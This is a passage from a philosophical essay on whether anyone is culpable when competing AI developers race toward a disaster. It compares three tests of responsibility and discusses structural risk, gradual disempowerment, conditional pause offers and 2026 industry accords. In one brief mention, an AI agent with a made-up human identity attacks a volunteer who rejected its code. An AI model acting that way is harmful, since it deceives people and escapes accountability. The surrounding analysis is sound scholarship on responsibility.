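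Even a good fit would not show that people judge correctly. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, who went to prison for his part in hiding its losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another CFO, but that this did not excuse him. Thompson objects that such an excuse would clear everyone, and that objection would be just as strong if most people accepted the excuse.

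None of the four main experiments included an outcome that is a void under all three tests, because in each one somebody had a clearly better option for avoiding the harm. A better experiment would give two players the same choice as Ruth and Paul, who had to guess where to meet, and make a third person lose money if the players' choices didn't match. Researchers could let the third person punish the players, and separately ask whether either player was responsible and what they should have done instead.

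If the third person, the victim, punished the players anyway but could not name a better choice, the punishment would be weak evidence that either player was responsible. If the victim said the players should have agreed on a plan beforehand, the researchers would learn that the victim had a larger decision tree in mind.

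## Two AI developers in a race, and the claim of no culpable actor

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect much of the danger to come from competition between developers. A company that would rather go slowly may hurry because its rival is hurrying, and the rival may be hurrying for the same reason. Researchers call this structural risk, meaning risk that arises from how a technology changes the incentives and relations among actors, rather than from one actor's misuse or accident. Some of them also take "structural" to imply that no particular person or organisation would be culpable for a disaster that resulted from an AI race.

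### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim

The term owes much to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They object to sorting all AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes. The remedies that follow, such as punishing a malicious user or training a careless engineer, leave out the pressures on those people.

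One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. According to a well-known but disputed account, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one nuclear power find another's missiles and submarines. The second power might then attack early in a crisis because it feared losing the ability to retaliate, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

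Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that if just one person or organisation acted differently, the danger would often remain about as great. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

They say that AI could harm society even if no one "obviously misuses" it, and that bad outcomes can come about without anyone wanting or intending them, but they never claim that nobody is culpable. People can be responsible for harms they did not want, as the two factories were for the dead fish. If no single change of behaviour would make much difference, nobody has a dependable veto, and there is a void under the guarantee test. That is not enough for a void under the other two tests, because under them people can be responsible for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone.

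Their own example shows the difference. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed someone. The car had detected the person early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new CEO, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineering alone would not have removed the risk. That seems right, but the engineers still switched off the brake. The pressure on them explains the decision and may reduce their blame for it, but it does not make the death a responsibility void.

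### Accountability in later work

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. A harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", if no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is such a group, they sort the harm into one of five other types by what the creators expected and intended. One of these is wilful indifference, where the creators foresee a substantial risk to society and go ahead anyway for profit or influence.

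Type 1 covers both diffusion and voids. Critch and Russell describe it as a case where no one is "uniquely" accountable, so several people could each be accountable. But they also say that an absence of responsibility can cause such harms. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market in minutes.

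The order of their questions matters for a race. Two rival developers are not a unified group, so a disaster they cause together is Type 1, whether or not each of them foresaw it. If each did, then each was wilfully indifferent in the ordinary sense, just as it would have been if it had caused the disaster alone. Critch and Russell offer their scheme as a guide to finding risks and choosing policies, and it may work well for that, but it doesn't establish who is to blame.

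More recent work describes losses of control that nobody plans. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how it could happen. Economies and states now serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work. Once AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on close human supervision will lose to companies that don't. Governments that depend on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to represent their citizens. The companies that gain can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to protect human workers by law.

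Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently disempower humanity without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. It would still require a great many human decisions, such as a manager's decision to remove the last human supervisor. The manager can argue that a company that kept its supervisors would only have gone out of business, with the same result for everyone else. A manager who has read the paper would find it harder to plead ignorance of the risk.

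*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption also matters for responsibility, because progress can continue uninterrupted even if someone could have interrupted it.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) is about accountability rather than responsibility voids, despite its title. Accountability here means having to explain one's conduct to somebody who can impose consequences. Nguyen and colleagues drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions that can make accountability unachievable, however hard people try, until the arrangement changes. They found 17 of these in OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who had rejected its proposed code. The agent had a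 made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

That person could not be called to account but may well have been responsible. Nguyen and colleagues add that some organisations benefit from such arrangements and keep them going. If an organisation could change the arrangement but prefers not to, a larger decision tree would include the option of changing it.

### Three illustrative races

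Whether anyone is responsible for the harm from a race depends on what pausing would have achieved. The three models below are only illustrations. In all three, developers A and B can each race or pause. Both race, and the harm occurs.

| When the harm occurs | Guarantee test | Dominance test | Probability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only if both race** | both responsible | both responsible | both responsible |
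| **If either races** | void | both responsible | both responsible |
| **If a developer misjudges how its rival will respond** | void | void | depends on what each expected |

Suppose that a developer whose rival isn't racing has time to test its systems properly, so the harm occurs only if both race. The outcomes are then the same as in the table for the two factories on the river, so both developers are responsible under all three tests, provided that each saw some chance that the other would race. Neither can defend itself by pointing out that the other was racing too.

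Now suppose that one hurried developer is enough to cause the harm, because anyone who builds a certain kind of system in a hurry will lose control of it. The table of outcomes is then the same as for the clemency petition. Neither developer could have prevented the harm alone, so there is a void under the guarantee test, and each can say that the other would have caused the harm anyway.

That plea fails under the probability test. Racing, like refusing clemency, is always a cause of the harm, so its avoidance potential is 0. Holding back is never a cause, so its avoidance potential is 1, however sure A is that B will race. The test depends on whether A had a better way to avoid being one of the causes of the harm, not on whether the harm would have happened anyway.

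A developer might answer that it is too much to ask a firm to give up its business to avoid taking part in a harm that will happen anyway. That is reasonable for a small firm facing ruin. But it is an argument that pausing was not an eligible option, or that racing was justified, and A has to support it with facts about what it would have lost by pausing, not just with B's determination to race.

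### When caution can backfire

A more serious defence is that a pause might have made things worse. Suppose the race could end badly either because the developers keep matching each other's pace until both skip their safety work, or because one gets so far ahead that nobody can check what it does.

A does not know what sort of rival B is. B may match A's pace, whether A pauses or speeds up. Or B may keep a steady pace whatever A does. In that case, a pause would give B an unchecked lead, while racing would keep the two level without escalation.

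| | B would follow a pause | B would not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | no harm | harm |
| **A races** | harm | no harm |

A's caution can increase or reduce safety depending on its rival, as with the interacting criteria on the farm-policy committee. Suppose that B faces the same table and that each developer would have paused if the other had, but both race. The escalation begins and the harm occurs. Neither developer had an option that was safe against both sorts of rival, and neither option dominates the other. So there is a responsibility void under the guarantee and dominance tests, although a pause by either developer would have prevented the harm.

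For the probability test, let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B following a pause. Whenever the harm occurs in this model, A's choice is one of its causes, so pausing has an avoidance potential of *p* and racing has 1 − *p*. A is responsible for racing if *p* is above 1/2. If A put the chance at 60 per cent, for example, pausing had an avoidance potential of 0.6 and racing only 0.4. If each developer put the chance of the other following at 40 per cent, there is a void under all three tests, of the same kind as when Ruth and Paul each act on a sensible guess and miss each other.

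This void depends on treating the two bad endings as one harm. If the harm is an accident caused by escalating haste, A could have ruled it out by pausing, since B can't escalate alone. Both developers are then responsible for the accident under all three tests, provided that each saw some chance that the other would match its pace. They could offer their fear of giving a rival an unchecked lead as a justification for racing, but they would have to defend it.

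Mohsen and Naumov faced a similar choice in their three-lakes example, and they counted the lakes together because each factory could only have moved the danger elsewhere. A defender of the void can make the same argument about the two developers. If either outcome would kill the same people, it is hard to see why those people should care which one a developer guarded against. But if the outcomes differ greatly, as a delayed product launch differs from a catastrophe, counting them together hides the comparison that the developer should have made.

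### Offering to pause if the rival does

In this model, A wants to pause against one type of rival and race against the other. A verifiable promise to pause if B pauses would let A do both.

| | B would follow a pause | B would not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | no harm | harm |
| **A races** | harm | no harm |
| **A offers to pause if B does** | no harm | no harm |

If B is willing to follow, it accepts the offer and both stop. If it isn't, A keeps racing, which is the safe response to an unwilling rival. The offer therefore dominates both pausing and racing. It also guarantees safety and has an avoidance potential of 1. Once such an offer is an eligible option, a developer who races instead of making it is responsible for the harm under all three tests, so there is no longer a responsibility void.

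The table assumes that a rival who would follow a real pause would also accept a promise of one. Even then, if each developer promises to stop as soon as the other stops, both can keep their promises and race forever. To avoid this, they need to agree on a date to stop, or have somebody check that both promises are in place and then tell both developers to stop.

Checking that B has really paused is harder. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B would follow, and that if B wouldn't, there is a 10 per cent chance that B would fake a pause without getting caught. The offer then has an avoidance potential of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.94, compared with 0.6 for racing and 0.4 for pausing. Under the probability test, the offer is still clearly the best option, and anyone who races instead is responsible.

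Under the dominance test, the same small chance of cheating is enough to create a responsibility void again, because racing would have been the better choice against a rival who cheated successfully. No inspection is perfect, so a developer could always escape responsibility under this test by pointing to the inspectors' error rate. I think this is a good reason to prefer the probability test for both arms races and AI races.

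### What developers have been able to do

By mid-2026, many people inside the industry thought no such offer was available. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It also says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

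Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one such tool in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for every leading developer to admit outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, similar to the access some bank supervisors have. The evaluators could then verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. If making the offer would break the law, a developer can say that the offer was not an eligible option.

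According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed to the proposal on the day it appeared. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing in public is easy, so this isn't strong evidence that any of them would follow a real pause. But it makes it harder for the same companies to insist later that their rivals would certainly have carried on.

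On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

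None of the four layers is a promise to pause if others do. External auditors could perhaps help to verify such a promise, but somebody would have to make it first. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Responsibility here means a duty to look after something in future. It doesn't settle who would be responsible for a disaster, but a company that has accepted the duty can hardly say afterwards that safety was nobody's job. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start.

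In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

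The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have much less effect. In the group's model, reported in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research at the company continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland, they use the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure isn't an independent check.

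A leading developer chose to delay for several weeks, which shows that one can ask a leading developer for a pause of that length. The delay is much weaker evidence that one can ask a developer to stop altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks that slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping the car.

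Häggström and Amodei seem to use different models. If developing powerful AI is dangerous whoever does it, then stopping never causes the disaster, and a developer who continues is responsible under the dominance and probability tests. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because, it argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is an argument that caution can backfire, and its strength depends on how likely the rival is to stop too.

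The same essay contains some evidence on this. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says that those companies soon take more interest in these practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing also induces others to race. Both observations suggest that rivals copy what they see, and against such rivals a pause is the safer choice. However, a company gives up much less by copying a practice that helps it recruit than by copying a pause, and neither observation is much evidence about developers in China.

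Lifland suggests a way to find out. The US would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if China seemed determined to carry on, and then as slowly as it could without losing the race. This resembles the offer to pause if the rival does, but the pause comes first. It works if the US can make up the ground it loses in a short pause. If Lifland is right that six weeks without pretraining sets a company back only a few days, a company could also test its rivals this way at little risk, though a pause that delays it so little might not persuade anybody to follow.

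### Three meanings of "no culpable actor"

The claim that a race had no culpable actor may mean that nobody was responsible for the harm. This is coherent, but how much it assumes depends on the test for responsibility. Under the guarantee test, it holds if no developer had a veto. The claim is then easy to establish but not very interesting, since the three directors who unanimously poison a river can also make it.

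Under the other two tests, the claim holds only if caution could have backfired. Under the probability test, each developer must also have thought its rival had at most an even chance of following. There must have been no workable conditional offer available, and nobody can have missed an earlier chance to arrange one.

The last condition is hard to meet when the companies' leaders can talk to each other. Ruth and Paul missed their meeting because they had no way to talk after they set out. The heads of the American developers met at the White House and agreed to meet again. If a race between their companies ends in disaster, a tree that includes those meetings will probably contain people who could have proposed a verified pause and didn't. A void is more plausible between American and Chinese developers, who have fewer ways to check on each other, but the analysis would then have to consider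 what their governments could have arranged.

One can also argue for a responsibility void by claiming that pausing was never an eligible option. That argument was convincing for the farmers of Palanpur, who might have starved. It is less convincing for a company that would lose market share, and even less so when a competitor has just paused for six weeks.

The claim may instead mean, also coherently, that the developers were responsible but had a good defence, so the disaster was a blameless harm. This requires a defence for every responsible party, and the usual one is that a more reckless rival would otherwise have won. That can't be true of both developers. If A was the more careful one, B had no such justification, though it might have an excuse if it reasonably believed that A was reckless. That condition is hard to meet, because each company has a strong motive to think badly of its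 rival. And if Mowshowitz is right that a leading company's racing makes others race, a company that helped create the pressure to race has less claim to use it as an excuse.

Amodei does not offer this defence in advance. He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He also says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that AI companies should be liable, in proportion to their fault, for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care. California's suit against OpenAI rests on a similar idea.

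The last possibility is that so many people contributed that each deserves only a little blame. This may accurately describe gradual disempowerment, in which millions of managers, investors and customers would each play a small part. But it contradicts the phrase "no culpable actor", because a person who is slightly culpable is still culpable. It also treats blame as a fixed amount to share out, which is no more plausible here than it was for the two snipers. And a race between two developers doesn't involve many people at the top. People who use the phrase in this sense should say that there is no *uniquely* culpable actor, which is close to what Critch and Russell say about Type 1.

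Defenders of the structural view can reply that if every executive in the industry were replaced, the new ones would face the same incentives and make much the same choices. If those who hold back lose their place to those who don't, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, then blaming executives changes only who is in charge. This is a good argument for changing the incentives, and a reason to doubt that punishing one company would end the race.

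Structural pressure doesn't show that the executives are innocent. To extend Zwetsloot and Dafoe's comparison, the steepness of a slope doesn't excuse a skier who reads the avalanche warning and then crosses above a village. Blame can also change the pressures developers face. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention legal liability, along with regulation, as a usual way for a country to alter structural pressures. If every developer knows it will have to answer for the harm it helps to cause, each gains less by racing.
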